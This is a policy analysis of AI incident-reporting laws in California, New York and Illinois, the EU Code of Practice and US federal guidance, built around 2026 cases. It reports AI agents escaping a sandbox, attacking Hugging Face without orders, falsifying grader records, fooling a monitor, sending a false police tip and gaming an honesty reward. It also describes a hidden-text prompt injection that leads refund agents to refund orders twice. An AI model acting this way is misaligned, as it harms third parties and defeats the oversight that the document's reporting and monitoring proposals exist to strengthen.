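The forms in California, New York and Illinois have the same four items: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. None of these states' laws requires the developer to name the exact model version, list the victims, explain the cause or describe what it has done since. A developer that learns more may amend its report but does not have to.

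By comparison, the EU's Code of Practice has nine items and requires a final report with the root cause. A company could complete the American form from a single internal email and would hardly need its traces, except to work out the date. Arnold and Llerena doubt that such a form could provide the information people wanted about the Hugging Face breach, such as how hard the sandbox was to escape, what pressures the prompts created and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company. A short first report is reasonable when the deadline is 72 hours, but the lack of any required follow-up is a weakness.

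New York may be able to correct this without a new law. The RAISE Act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements, explicitly including information after a critical safety incident. California's Office of Emergency Services has no comparable power under SB 53, which lets it adopt incident reporting regulations only to accept a federal standard in place of the state's own.

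### Other ways for monitoring data to reach the state

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California, a developer can choose another reasonable schedule itself, while in New York the office must agree to it. The summary could include an event too small for an incident report if the company considers the event relevant to its assessment.

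SB 53 expressly allows officials to pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but it has no such provision for these summaries and lets only staff who need to know see them. The Illinois bill is similar. Arnold and Llerena find this confusing, since assessments of unreleased models are among the most likely sources of information about national security. New York's office may forward both the summaries and incident reports.

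Each large developer must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents and how it manages the risk that a model gets around oversight during internal use. The state can penalise a company that does not follow its own framework. If a company's framework promises to monitor all its internal agents and the company leaves some unmonitored, it breaks the law even if nothing goes wrong. The framework requirement could affect monitoring more than the reporting duty does, although a cautious company can respond by promising less.

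SB 53 also protects employees responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents when they take certain concerns to the Attorney General or a federal authority. These employees probably include many of the people who review alerts. A large developer must give them an anonymous internal channel, give monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and share the concerns and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter. Concerns about a dismissed alert could therefore reach the board even if the alert's owner disagrees. The Illinois bill has similar rules, but the RAISE Act does not.

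### The four kinds of critical safety incident

Everything depends on whether an event is a "critical safety incident". The three laws define the term in the same way, as any of the following:

1. Somebody gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, changes them or takes them, and death or bodily injury results. (The weights are the numbers that the developer adjusts in training and that determine the model's output.)
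2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An incident in the first or third category must be reported if it injures even one person. If no one is injured, neither category requires a company to report even the theft of its most dangerous model. The EU's Code of Practice requires companies to report such a theft within five days.

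The second category depends on the definition of catastrophic risk, which has two parts. The developer's model must materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user. A catastrophic risk is only the risk of such a disaster, but it can hardly materialise until the disaster has happened. The state would then know about it anyway, as Arnold and Llerena point out.

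Property includes intangible property, so stolen code and data count towards the billion dollars, but a fall in a company's share price does not.

SB 53's whistleblower rules use a second, broader definition, which covers stolen weights that lead only to property damage and is not limited to frontier models. This definition helps determine which employees are protected. It does not change what the company must report, but it shows that legislators considered a lower threshold and could have used it for reporting too.

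### Was the Hugging Face breach a critical safety incident?

The first three categories are easy to rule out. There is no sign that the breach hurt anyone, and the damage was far below the $1 billion threshold in the definition of catastrophic risk. The breach did match two of the three kinds of conduct in that definition, because the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight and evaded OpenAI's control.

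That leaves the fourth category, and the breach has to meet every part of it.

When Arnold and Llerena considered in July whether the agents had deceived their developer, OpenAI, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing. Arnold and Llerena thought the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The transcripts have since strengthened the case for deception, because some agents wrote false entries in a record they expected OpenAI's grader to read. The disguised change to Hugging Face's code is weaker evidence of this, because it did not target OpenAI.

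**Subverting controls or monitoring.** The false entries were only small tests, and OpenAI says it observed no effect on the logs its monitors receive. The definition seems to require only that the model used deception to subvert controls or monitoring, not that it succeeded. It is debatable whether testing if a record can be falsified counts as trying to subvert monitoring. The sandbox escape certainly subverted a control, but the agents did it by exploiting a software flaw, which is not obviously deception.

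The breach probably meets the requirement that the behaviour occur outside a test designed to elicit it, because OpenAI designed the test to measure hacking ability, not to find out whether agents would deceive the company. Arnold and Llerena reach a similar conclusion, noting that the test also did not provide for an attack on a real company.

**Materially increased catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena regard this as the hardest part to satisfy, because the breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, far short of the mass harm in the definition. One could reply that about 700 agents joined an attack that nobody had ordered, which certainly seems to make a disastrous cyberattack more likely. But the laws require the deception itself to demonstrate the increased risk, and the alarming part of this case was the break-in, not a few false log entries. The laws also do not specify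 a baseline for measuring the increase.

California officials found that the breach did not meet the threshold. The text supports that finding, mainly because of the last requirement, although a reasonable official could have decided otherwise.

Even if the breach had qualified, California's 15-day deadline would have passed before the best evidence was available. Counting from July 20, when the two companies connected their investigations, the deadline would have been August 4, about three weeks before the outside investigators published their findings. OpenAI would have had to judge without those findings whether its agents had deceived it. Arnold and Llerena object to this kind of rule because a company may have to investigate an event fully to find out whether it must report it, while the purpose of a report is to prompt that investigation, and they would prefer a rule that covers more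 events.

Anthropic's cases fit the reporting categories no better. Its models' break-ins, the false police tip and the visa applications caused no known injuries, and the models mostly misled outsiders, if they misled anyone. The closest match to the fourth category may be an episode inside the company, in which Claude Mythos Preview learned during training to add disclaimers that exploited a reward for honesty. This arguably deceived the developer, but it would be hard to argue that it showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

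### California's first year

SB 53 came into force just before the incidents of 2026 and has so far added little to what the public knows about them. The details of the Hugging Face breach came from the two companies and from outside investigators invited by OpenAI, none of whom acted because of a report to California.

SB 53 exempts incident reports from the state's public records law, so the Office of Emergency Services may have received some that outsiders do not know about. Its first annual summary of anonymised and aggregated information is due from January 1, 2027. If developers read the definition as the officials did, the summary could list no incidents for a year in which AI agents broke into several organisations, so a count of zero would not be evidence that the year was safe.

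SB 53 also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by January 1, 2027 and every year after that, whether to update three definitions that determine which companies the law covers: "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The review does not include "critical safety incident", so the definition that excluded the Hugging Face breach will stay as it is unless the legislature takes it up separately. In New York and Illinois, the annual report must include any recommended changes to the law, not just changes to particular definitions.

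Members of the public can also file reports. In principle, Hugging Face could have reported the breach itself, but when it disclosed the intrusion it did not know whose model was responsible, and the form includes a question about why the event qualifies. The Office of Emergency Services must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review reports from anyone else.

### New York prepares

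New York has set up more administrative infrastructure than California. The responsible office, the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), opened a registration portal on November 10, 2026. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that large frontier developers must register by January 1, 2027. The portal requires a login, and neither the law nor the state's announcement names the companies that must use it, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). However, the RAISE Act requires the office to publish a list of registered companies.

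A company that registers must give its addresses and three named contacts, and a private company must also list everyone who owns 5% or more of it. Without a current registration, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and the office can charge it $1,000 for each day it is late. Registered companies share the cost of the office. The Illinois bill has almost the same system, but companies would renew every year instead of every two years.

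It is less clear that New York will have enough staff. Spangler (2026), in *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, reported the hire in September, a little over three months before the law takes effect. The Attorney General announced a separate enforcement unit on November 17 and was still hiring for it. Because the companies pay for the oversight office, it can grow without competing for money from the state's general budget, but people who can assess a frontier laboratory's account of an incident are scarce and expensive.

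*New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) describes a proposed second version of the act that would require independent audits, give regulators more authority to examine how companies develop models, and potentially limit the computing power they use. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, but these will check whether a company follows the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, not whether it missed an incident.

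### The federal position

At the federal level, the pressure on companies to disclose incidents comes from the White House. After Anthropic disclosed the visa applications and its other cases in October 2026, a White House task force demanded that developers disclose such incidents immediately and ordered a process for doing so.

This demand covers far more than the state laws do. The visa applications, for example, fall far short of a critical safety incident under California law. But no statute requires companies to meet the demand, so a company that ignores it does not break a general reporting law. A large laboratory has other reasons to comply, such as government contracts and the wish to avoid stricter requirements, but a smaller developer may not.

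"Immediately" is also less precise than "72 hours". If the duty to report starts with the event, Anthropic was months late in reporting the visa applications. If it starts when the company notices the event, a company with poor monitoring gets more time.

Bills such as the FRONTIER Act are pending in Congress. A federal law could override state laws, and SB 53 expressly does not apply where that happens. Or it could leave state laws in place and become an alternative way to comply. All three states can designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose incident reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as their own, and a developer can then choose to follow it instead of the state's rules.

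Guidance documents are eligible, so California or New York could designate even a voluntary federal text. A developer that chose to comply this way would violate state law if it failed to meet the federal standard. New York would still receive a copy of every report sent to federal authorities. In Illinois, the federal document must also require independent audits.

### The ten voluntary practices

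The most obvious candidate for a source of US reporting duties is *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training*, which NIST, NSA and CISA published on October 16, 2026. It sets out ten practices, mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. Each practice relates to something that went wrong that year.

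| Stage | Practice | A case from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Design and implement technical controls | Many of OpenAI's research agents shared one set of credentials |
| Prepare | 2. Get the organisation and its staff ready to respond | OpenAI and Hugging Face found out almost by accident that they were investigating the same event |
| Detect | 3. Monitor for unexpected activity | No monitoring caught the takeover of a German wiki, which lasted two months |
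| Detect | 4. Validate and secure the monitors | An Anthropic monitor accepted a model's claim that its surroundings were simulated |
| Respond | 5. Collect, keep and analyse evidence | OpenAI's transcripts had no times for individual actions |
| Respond | 6. Mitigate and shut down undesired activity | OpenAI began to stop its tests 22 days after the first alert |
| Recover | 7. Verify and strengthen containment before resuming | OpenAI resumed its tests on July 7, and agents reached the internet the next day |
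| Report | 8. Coordinate with affected parties | The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days |
| Report | 9. Notify government | SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach |
| Report | 10. Share information publicly | OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki for weeks before confirming the takeover |

The technical advice is to give agents access only to what their task requires and, where possible, to let them reach only approved network addresses through a monitored gateway. Companies should also discard computing environments after one use and limit the channels through which agents can communicate. They should write down in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, automate the response, and assume that agents will frequently find and exploit flaws and configuration errors. These measures would have made the Hugging Face breach much harder,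 but a list of approved addresses does not help if the gateway itself has an undiscovered flaw.

NIST, NSA and CISA also want companies to give agents instructions that clearly state the task's scope and limits. This would have helped in the Philadelphia case, where the instructions did not rule out submitting forms. However, breaching an unwritten limit can still be a control incident, because the definition covers "explicit or implicit" policies, and a footnote gives unauthorised communication with outsiders as an example. This strengthens the case for calling the false tip a control incident.

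The second practice is for companies to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, rehearse their response, and create a channel through which outsiders can report incidents to them. A company that receives such a report can check its own traces, which is often the quickest way to settle who was responsible. The three agencies list severity scores as an area for future work, so for now companies will score incidents differently, and an incident rated serious at one may be rated minor at another.

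The guidance sets a much lower threshold for reporting than the state laws, because a control incident does not require injury or deception. A laboratory that follows the guidance would tell the government about events it could lawfully keep from California. But the practices are voluntary, and the companies most likely to follow them are probably those that already disclose the most.

### What the victims get

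Coordination with affected parties is the first of the three practices on reporting. It matters a great deal because nobody in the American system is otherwise required to tell the victim anything. Developers send critical safety incident reports to a state office. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must also alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. Even then, these laws do not require the developer to warn the people at risk or the company whose systems its agents have entered, nor do they require the state to pass on the warning.

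This is too little, as the Hugging Face case shows. The victim needed to know during the attack who was behind it, what the agents had taken and whether they still had access. A confidential report to an emergency office two weeks later would not have helped. Arnold and Llerena list as an open question how quickly OpenAI alerted affected parties, and they want governments to have the power to send information to vulnerable companies where appropriate. A voluntary practice helps victims only if the company responsible has noticed the incident and chooses to follow the practice.

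Other laws, such as those on data breaches, may entitle some victims to a notice. But they were written for cases of stolen personal data, and a police department that receives a fabricated tip has not had any personal data stolen.

New York's register could help victims who do not know which developer to contact. From January, DIGIT will hold three contacts for every large frontier developer, each responsible for answering government inquiries about the law. If a company reported an attack by an unidentified agent, DIGIT could ask all of these developers within an hour to check their logs for the addresses and accounts involved, whereas Hugging Face waited a week for that information. The RAISE Act does not require DIGIT to make such inquiries, and victims could not use the published register to make their own because it will omit the contact details.

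## What should trigger a report, and how soon

Most AI incident laws require companies to report only after serious harm. Legislators could instead require a report whenever an agent escapes its limits or comes close to doing so, even if no harm results. An earlier trigger gives authorities more to learn from, but it requires better monitoring and produces more reports.

### Harm, loss of control and near misses

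| Trigger | What monitoring must detect | What goes unreported | Likely number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm done | Effects on people, property and services, often outside the company | Escapes and break-ins that happened to do little damage | A few a year, perhaps none |
| Loss of control without harm | Actions outside the agent's limits, and evidence that nobody ordered them | Attempts that a safeguard stopped, and harm from ordinary mistakes | Probably dozens a year from the largest developers |
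| Near misses | Blocked or abandoned attempts, and how close they came to succeeding | Attempts that nobody recognises as dangerous | Thousands a year or more, depending on the definition |

A reporting rule based on harm relies least on a company's own monitoring, because victims often notice the harm first. Hugging Face, for example, cut off its intruders a week before OpenAI knew that they were OpenAI's agents. But whether an agent's behaviour causes harm often depends on luck. A spam filter stopped the false murder tip, but on another website the same behaviour might have sent detectives to an innocent person's home. The number of harmful incidents is therefore a poor measure of how well a company controls its agents.

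To detect a loss of control, a monitor has to compare what the agent did with what it was allowed to do. The company also needs the agent's instructions to show that nobody ordered the action. The number of reports would be manageable. OpenAI and Anthropic together disclosed about a dozen events of roughly this kind in 2026, plus the smaller cases that Anthropic published in October. The true number is probably higher, because both companies overlooked some events at first, but an authority could handle several times as many. This trigger cannot replace the first one, because an AI can cause harm without escaping any limits, as when a medical chatbot recommends a fatal dose.

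Near misses are the hardest to count. If the payment system rejects a stolen password used by the refund agent, the retailer finds out only if the system logs rejections and somebody asks why the agent had a password at all. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim's comparison of nine industries, cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm and less than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that there are up to 300 near misses for every harmful event. At that ratio, ten harmful events a year would come with 3,000 near misses. At two hours each, reading them all would take three or four full-time officials, which a national authority could afford.

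For AI agents the ratio could be much higher, because software can record every refused action, while nurses report only what they notice. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, so a rule requiring a report for every blocked attempt could have produced thousands of reports in one weekend, all about the same problem. Requiring one report per cause would be better.

### The case for wider triggers

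*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reports that none of the year's incidents came to light through mandatory reporting. The public learned of them from independent researchers, AI companies, the victims of break-ins and government evaluators. GovAI therefore wants reporting duties to cover near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. Including incidents from these stages would matter most in the EU, where lawyers still disagree about whether the AI Act covers an agent that escapes from a test.

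GovAI proposes further measures to make these proposals more practical. Developers would have to preserve specified data and make it easier to attribute an agent's actions to its operator. Without a rule on preserving data, a company could lawfully delete the only record of a near miss before anyone asked about it. GovAI also wants independent investigations of the most serious incidents and near misses.

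Arnold and Llerena of the Institute for Law and AI would base triggers on how much a report is likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. They suggest events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that show a failure of safety or security. Companies would have to report stolen model weights and loss of control even if no harm followed. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary, so nobody would have to settle what an agent "intended" before filing.

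They argue that a wide trigger is fair as long as the report is short, and that legislators should save narrow triggers for more burdensome disclosures. They also want agencies to be able to adjust the list of reportable events, because officials who understand a type of event well no longer need a report of every case.

Asking what would surprise the government is the right way to choose what goes on the list, but it would make a poor legal test by itself because the company would have to make that judgment. A laboratory that had already seen ten sandbox escapes could describe the eleventh as expected. Naming specific events, such as an agent using credentials that nobody gave it, would leave much less room for argument.

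### Volume, weak analysis and reasons not to look

The Frontier Model Forum warned in May 2026, two months before the Hugging Face breach, that overly broad definitions could produce so many reports that officials miss the serious ones. It prefers voluntary channels for near misses and other early signs. Its members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which would have to do the reporting. But people outside the AI industry have the same concern. At public meetings in June about a planned US rule on cyber incidents, several speakers predicted that the rule's definition would flood CISA with low-value information, according to Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026).

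A reporting rule can also produce too little information. US electricity companies report certain cyber incidents under a standard called CIP-008-6. According to Ampyx Cyber's *CIRCIA Harmonization* (2026), the standard produced sixteen reports in its first four years, and none met the standard's definition of a "Reportable Cyber Security Incident".

The Forum's objection to vague definitions is stronger. Wei and Heim describe how carmakers exploited unclear rules on which documents about safety defects they had to give the US road safety regulator. The carmakers denied that defects existed or that the problems concerned safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied. However, a definition can be both broad and precise. "Any agent that gains administrator rights without permission" covers many harmless events, but almost everyone would apply it in the same way.

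An authority that received three thousand short notices would learn that agents often try to get around their limits, but not why. Near-miss reports are useful for learning only if they describe the circumstances in enough detail, and a company that has to write thousands of them will probably write them badly. It would make more sense to collect brief details of all near misses and investigate a few thoroughly.

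The most serious objection is that a company that must report whatever it finds benefits from finding less. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that firms may deliberately keep less documentation when they fear it will be used in court. Arnold and Llerena see a similar danger in laws that require reporting only as part of a risk assessment, because a company can avoid reporting by assessing less unless the law sets minimum requirements for the assessment.

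Near misses make this problem worse because hardly anyone outside the company can notice them. If an agent harms a customer, the customer may complain, and if it enters another company's systems, that company may trace it. But nobody outside the retailer would learn of a refused password. A legal duty to report near misses would be very difficult to enforce, so it would fall most heavily on the companies with the best monitoring. This is a good reason to start with a protected voluntary channel for most near misses, while making reporting mandatory for loss of control. GovAI's proposal to include near misses in mandatory reporting would work better if it were limited to a short list of severe ones, such as an agent nearly copying its own weights out of the company.

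There is some evidence that mandatory reporting changes behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a 2023 study of US state laws that require companies to report data breaches to the Attorney General. These laws reduced consumer complaints about identity theft by 10.1% on average, possibly because companies became more careful. Some states had exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies used the exemption even when thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%.

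### What nine industries show

Wei and Heim examined US reporting systems in nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. They describe each system by seven design choices. The right-hand column shows the same choices for California's AI law, SB 53.

| Design choice | Options | California's SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning about safety, or holding companies accountable | Some of both |
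| Who submits and receives reports | Companies, employees, users, victims, third parties, governments | Developers and the public report to an emergency office |
| Type of incident | Safety, security or rights | Mainly safety |
| How far the risk has materialised | Hazard, exposure to the hazard, near miss or harm | Mainly harm |
| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | Mandatory for developers |
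| Anonymity of the reporter | Open, confidential or anonymous | Confidential |
| What happens afterwards | Sharing, public disclosure, audit or regulatory action | Sharing with other officials and an annual summary |

Few reporting systems are designed both to help people learn from incidents and to hold companies accountable. Pilots are more likely to report their mistakes honestly to someone who cannot punish them, but an authority cannot hold an airline accountable without the power to punish. Wei and Heim conclude that a government with both goals may need two systems.

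The best-known system for learning is the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, runs it for the aviation regulator, the FAA. NASA removes identifying details from the reports, and the FAA generally cannot use them for enforcement. The FAA also involved the industry in the design from early on.

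The US railway regulator copied this model, with NASA again receiving the reports, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Some later left because they thought the system was ineffective. Protection and a neutral recipient are therefore not enough if companies see no benefit in taking part.

Wei and Heim suspect that AI resembles rail more than aviation. AI developers compete intensely, keep technical details secret and have almost no unions, whereas unions help run some of the FAA's other voluntary programmes. But only a handful of companies train the most capable models, so a voluntary system for frontier AI could succeed with six or seven participants. A system for the many companies that use AI would face the same difficulty as rail.

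In most of these industries, companies must report severe harm, while near-miss reporting tends to be voluntary. Mandatory reports usually go to a regulator. Reports meant for learning often go to an agency without power over the industry, partly because people trust it more. Such an agency also has less reason to discourage reports that could make the regulator look bad. For AI, a commentary in Independent Australia proposes that Australia's AI Safety Institute keep a register of near misses and publish recurring lessons, while existing regulators set the thresholds in their own fields. In the United States, bills in Congress have proposed a voluntary system at NIST, also not a regulator.

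Accepting reports from several groups also helps. One study estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in its database and added details to another 7%. With AI, much of the information will probably reach the deployer first. In a European Commission poll of consumers who had trouble with a product, 81% had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and 10% a public authority. If customers report problems with AI the same way, a developer will rarely hear of harm unless deployers pass on complaints.

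These comparisons show the options, but they can't establish which would work for AI. The study covers only American systems and does not compare their costs with their benefits.

### Three clocks

Every incident has at least three important times: when it happened, when the company detected it and when the company notified somebody. Most legal deadlines cover only the time between detection and notification.

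Suppose AI agents at two companies break into a hospital's computers on the same day. Both companies must report within 72 hours of confirming an incident.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks in | March 1 | March 1 |
| Staff confirm the incident | March 2 | June 9 |
| The authority receives a report | March 6 | June 10 |
| Time from the event to the report | 5 days | 101 days |
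| Result under the 72-hour rule | One day late | On time |

Only Company A has broken the law, even though the authority learned of Company B's incident three months later. If B had never looked, it would have had nothing to report. Real cases follow the same pattern. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip after 81 days, and for most of that time Anthropic had not noticed it.

Counting the deadline from the event would be worse, because a company can't report what it doesn't know. A company that searched its old records and found a six-month-old incident would also have to admit missing the deadline, even though the law should encourage searches like Anthropic's review of its past transcripts.

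A more promising rule would start the reporting period when a reasonably careful company would have noticed the incident. US health privacy rules treat a breach as discovered on the first day that reasonable diligence would have revealed it. An AI authority would need a similar standard for reasonable monitoring. The standard could specify which activities a company must monitor, how long an alert may wait for a reviewer, and how often the company must test its monitors with planted incidents. GovAI's proposed rules on preserving data would help the authority check afterwards whether the company met the standard.

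Practitioners told NIST that no agreed monitoring standards exist, and any detailed standard could soon be out of date. Smaller companies might also be unable to afford what a frontier laboratory can. It would make sense to start with the largest developers and with tests of dangerous abilities, where slow detection can do the most damage.

A much easier improvement would be for every report to state all three times. California, New York and Illinois ask for the date of the incident but not when the company detected it, so officials cannot tell whether they are dealing with Company A or Company B. Arnold and Llerena include the time between breach and detection among the facts the public needed about Hugging Face. New York's office could probably add this question itself. Companies could still lie or interpret "detected" generously, but their own logs would make this riskier.

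### A short notice, then a full report

The Frontier Model Forum warns that some deadlines assume a company has already found the root cause or assessed the full impact, which leads to either an unreliable report or an unreasonable burden. The Hugging Face case supports this, since both companies initially misunderstood why the agents had attacked.

But the Forum's warning is about analysis, and a first notice needs very little of it. A company usually knows within hours which system was involved, roughly when the event began, whether it has stopped and whom to call. MIT CAMS's *Why Companies Need to Start Sharing More Information About Cyberattacks* similarly argues that companies immediately know when they discovered an attack but learn the date of full recovery only much later, so different facts should have different deadlines.

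Arnold and Llerena would require only a simple notice at first when a fast report would interfere with stopping the damage, and a thorough report afterwards or on request. Wei and Heim consider a similar arrangement suitable for severe AI incidents. The EU's Code of Practice already works roughly like this, but its first report has seven items, and four or five would be less of a burden. The American state laws require a short first report, but their weakness is that they don't require a second one.

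A full report still needs a deadline, because a company that can wait until it has "resolved" the incident may keep the investigation open. For example, an authority could require an explanation within 60 days of the first notice and allow the company to mark what remains uncertain.

Arnold and Llerena also suggest that events like the Hugging Face breach could have longer reporting deadlines than the few events that require an immediate police response. A longer deadline is reasonable for a report to a state office, but a warning to the victim needs its own, much shorter deadline.

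### One event, several reports

Laws other than AI laws may also apply. Suppose a European bank with a US business runs a customer-service agent on a cloud host. Without being told to, the agent finds an administrator's password, copies customer records to a public website and overloads the payment system for a day.

| Law | Who might have to report | What matters | First deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
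| GDPR, the EU's data protection law | The bank | Whether the leak of personal data puts people at risk | 72 hours after becoming aware |
| DORA, the EU's law on computer failures in finance | The bank | Whether the disruption counts as major | 4 hours after classifying it as major, and at most 24 hours after becoming aware |
| NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity law for important sectors | The cloud host | Whether its own service suffered significantly | 24 hours after becoming aware |
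| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | The model's developer | Whether the model led to a listed harm | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
| CIRCIA, a US law on cyber incidents in critical infrastructure | The bank's US business, once the rule takes effect | Whether the incident had a substantial effect on the business | 72 hours after reasonably believing that it happened |

The American state AI laws would probably not require a report, because nobody was hurt. The other deadlines start at different moments, so the bank's log has to show when staff became aware of the event, when they classified it and what they believed at each point. Each company also knows only part of what happened. The bank knows whose data leaked, the host knows how long its machines were overloaded, and the developer knows which model acted, so each authority may receive an accurate report and still not understand the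 event.

CIRCIA is not yet in force. CISA missed its October 2025 deadline for the final rule, which went to the White House for review on October 1, 2026 and was still there on November 10, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). Until the rule takes effect, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA.

American companies already complain about overlapping duties. In July the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, counted 117 federal cybersecurity regulations from 37 agencies and held a panel with six industry representatives. According to Ampyx Cyber, participants from finance said one incident could require reports within 72 hours to the credit union regulator, within 24 to 72 hours under CIRCIA and within four business days under stock market rules. Six people chosen from organisations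 that had commented on earlier proposals can't represent whole industries, but the deadlines they described do conflict.

### A common form, and what it is for

The European Commission has proposed a single entry point where a company would report once and the relevant authorities would share the information. This proposal is separate from the July amendment to the AI Act, though both belong to the same reform package. Bird & Bird's *Digital Omnibus package* explains that the entry point would cover NIS2, GDPR, DORA and two other laws. The proposal would also extend the GDPR notification deadline to 96 hours and limit notifications to high-risk breaches.

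Telefónica's *Regulatory Simplification* points out that the plan leaves out AI incidents. DIGITALEUROPE's *Digital omnibus a first step and what must come next now* (2026) calls for adding the AI Act and requiring one template for everything. It argues that the different deadlines force companies to file premature updates.

On October 21, EU member states agreed to replace the single European entry point with one in each country, plus a central information point, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026). Negotiations will begin when the European Parliament has its own position. National entry points could build on existing systems such as Luxembourg's SERIMA, which can handle several laws and regulators. However, a company that operates in ten countries might still have to use ten entry points, which would remove much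 of the benefit.

The United States is trying to connect its existing reporting rules. Under the proposed CIRCIA rule, a company would not have to report to CISA if it had already given another agency "substantially similar" information within a similar timeframe (Davis Wright Tremaine, *CISA Seeks Additional Feedback on Cybersecurity Reporting Rules*, 2026). The scope of this exception depends heavily on how CISA interprets "similar". National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said in September that officials had paid "a lot of attention" to fitting the final rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026). Electricity companies can already use one Department of Energy form for two reporting systems.

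On November 9, CISA introduced a more detailed form for cyber incidents. It covers malware, social engineering, hacking and insider threats, and uses ATT&CK, a standard vocabulary for attackers' behaviour. Hugging Face could have used it to describe much of the intrusion into its systems. OpenAI would have found it harder to use, because its own agents were neither outside attackers nor employees. A common form for AI incidents would need at least the model version, the agent's instructions and the limits the agent breached. It should also have a case number that every company involved can use, so that authorities can link the reports from the bank, the host and the developer.

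Jason Healey's *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?* (2026) cites a US government count of 13 forms and 10 websites for reporting cyber incidents. Only three of the 22 agencies with reporting requirements accept another agency's form. Healey, a cyber policy specialist, doubts that common forms can solve the underlying problem. He argues that attempts to harmonise the rules will fail until governments know which decisions each report is meant to support. That purpose should determine the report's deadline and questions. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Cyber Incident Reporting Framework Global Edition* (2023) similarly distinguishes reports for identifying trends, warning others and responding to an attack, which need different amounts of detail.

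Applied to AI, Healey's argument leads to different triggers for different purposes.

| Purpose | Trigger | What the recipient needs | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect victims and likely targets | An agent enters, or is about to enter, someone else's system | Addresses and accounts used, whether access continues, a contact | Within hours |
| Check whether the company acted properly | Harm or loss of control | The sequence of events, the three times and the response | Within weeks |
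| Learn how failures happen | Near misses as well | The circumstances, the likely cause and the safeguard that worked | In batches, every few months |

This would resolve much of the dispute between GovAI and the Frontier Model Forum. Companies would report near misses to authorities in batches, without a 72-hour deadline, so they would have time for the analysis that makes these reports useful.

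Healey's approach has a weakness when the technology is new, because officials don't always know in advance what information they will need. Nobody designing a form in 2025 would have thought to ask whether agents were leaving one another messages on an abandoned wiki. Forms for AI incidents therefore need an open question about anything unexpected, and the authority needs the power to ask further questions. Every agency might also state its own purpose and use it to justify another form. To prevent this, governments could require an agency to show that no existing report contains the information it wants.

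## How companies share information with one another

A report to an authority may take months to help another company, if it ever does. Companies can also warn one another directly, without waiting for an event to meet a legal definition.

### From one company's logs to a competitor's defences

Suppose the developer of the refund agent's language model finds the same hidden sentence, in white text on a white background, in forty emails to six retailers. It is a fake note from the payments supervisor with an instruction to refund the order twice, and some of the agents did so. A competing developer sells a model for similar agents, so the thieves will probably try the same trick on those agents next.

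An analyst first has to decide whether the pattern is worth sharing. A single odd email isn't worth sharing, but forty suggest that somebody is reusing a method. The analyst would also check whether the method is new and whether it works on other models. A company that passes on everything it flags leaves the recipients to sort out what matters. In a May 2026 issue brief, the Frontier Model Forum warns that vague sharing schemes can overwhelm participants with low-value information and still fail to get information to those who need it most, because nobody is responsible for receiving it.

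Next, the analyst cleans the traces by removing customers' names and order numbers, which the competitor doesn't need, and the retailers' confidential instructions to their agents. The analyst keeps the hidden sentence, the formatting trick, the dates and the share of agents that obeyed. Deciding whether to share the senders' email addresses is harder. Some may belong to innocent people whose accounts the thieves stole, but they are also the quickest way for the competitor to find the same thieves. As a compromise, the analyst can replace each address with a hash, a code computed from it, and the competitor can hash the addresses in its own records and look for matches. This only partly protects the addresses, since anyone can hash likely addresses and check for matches too.

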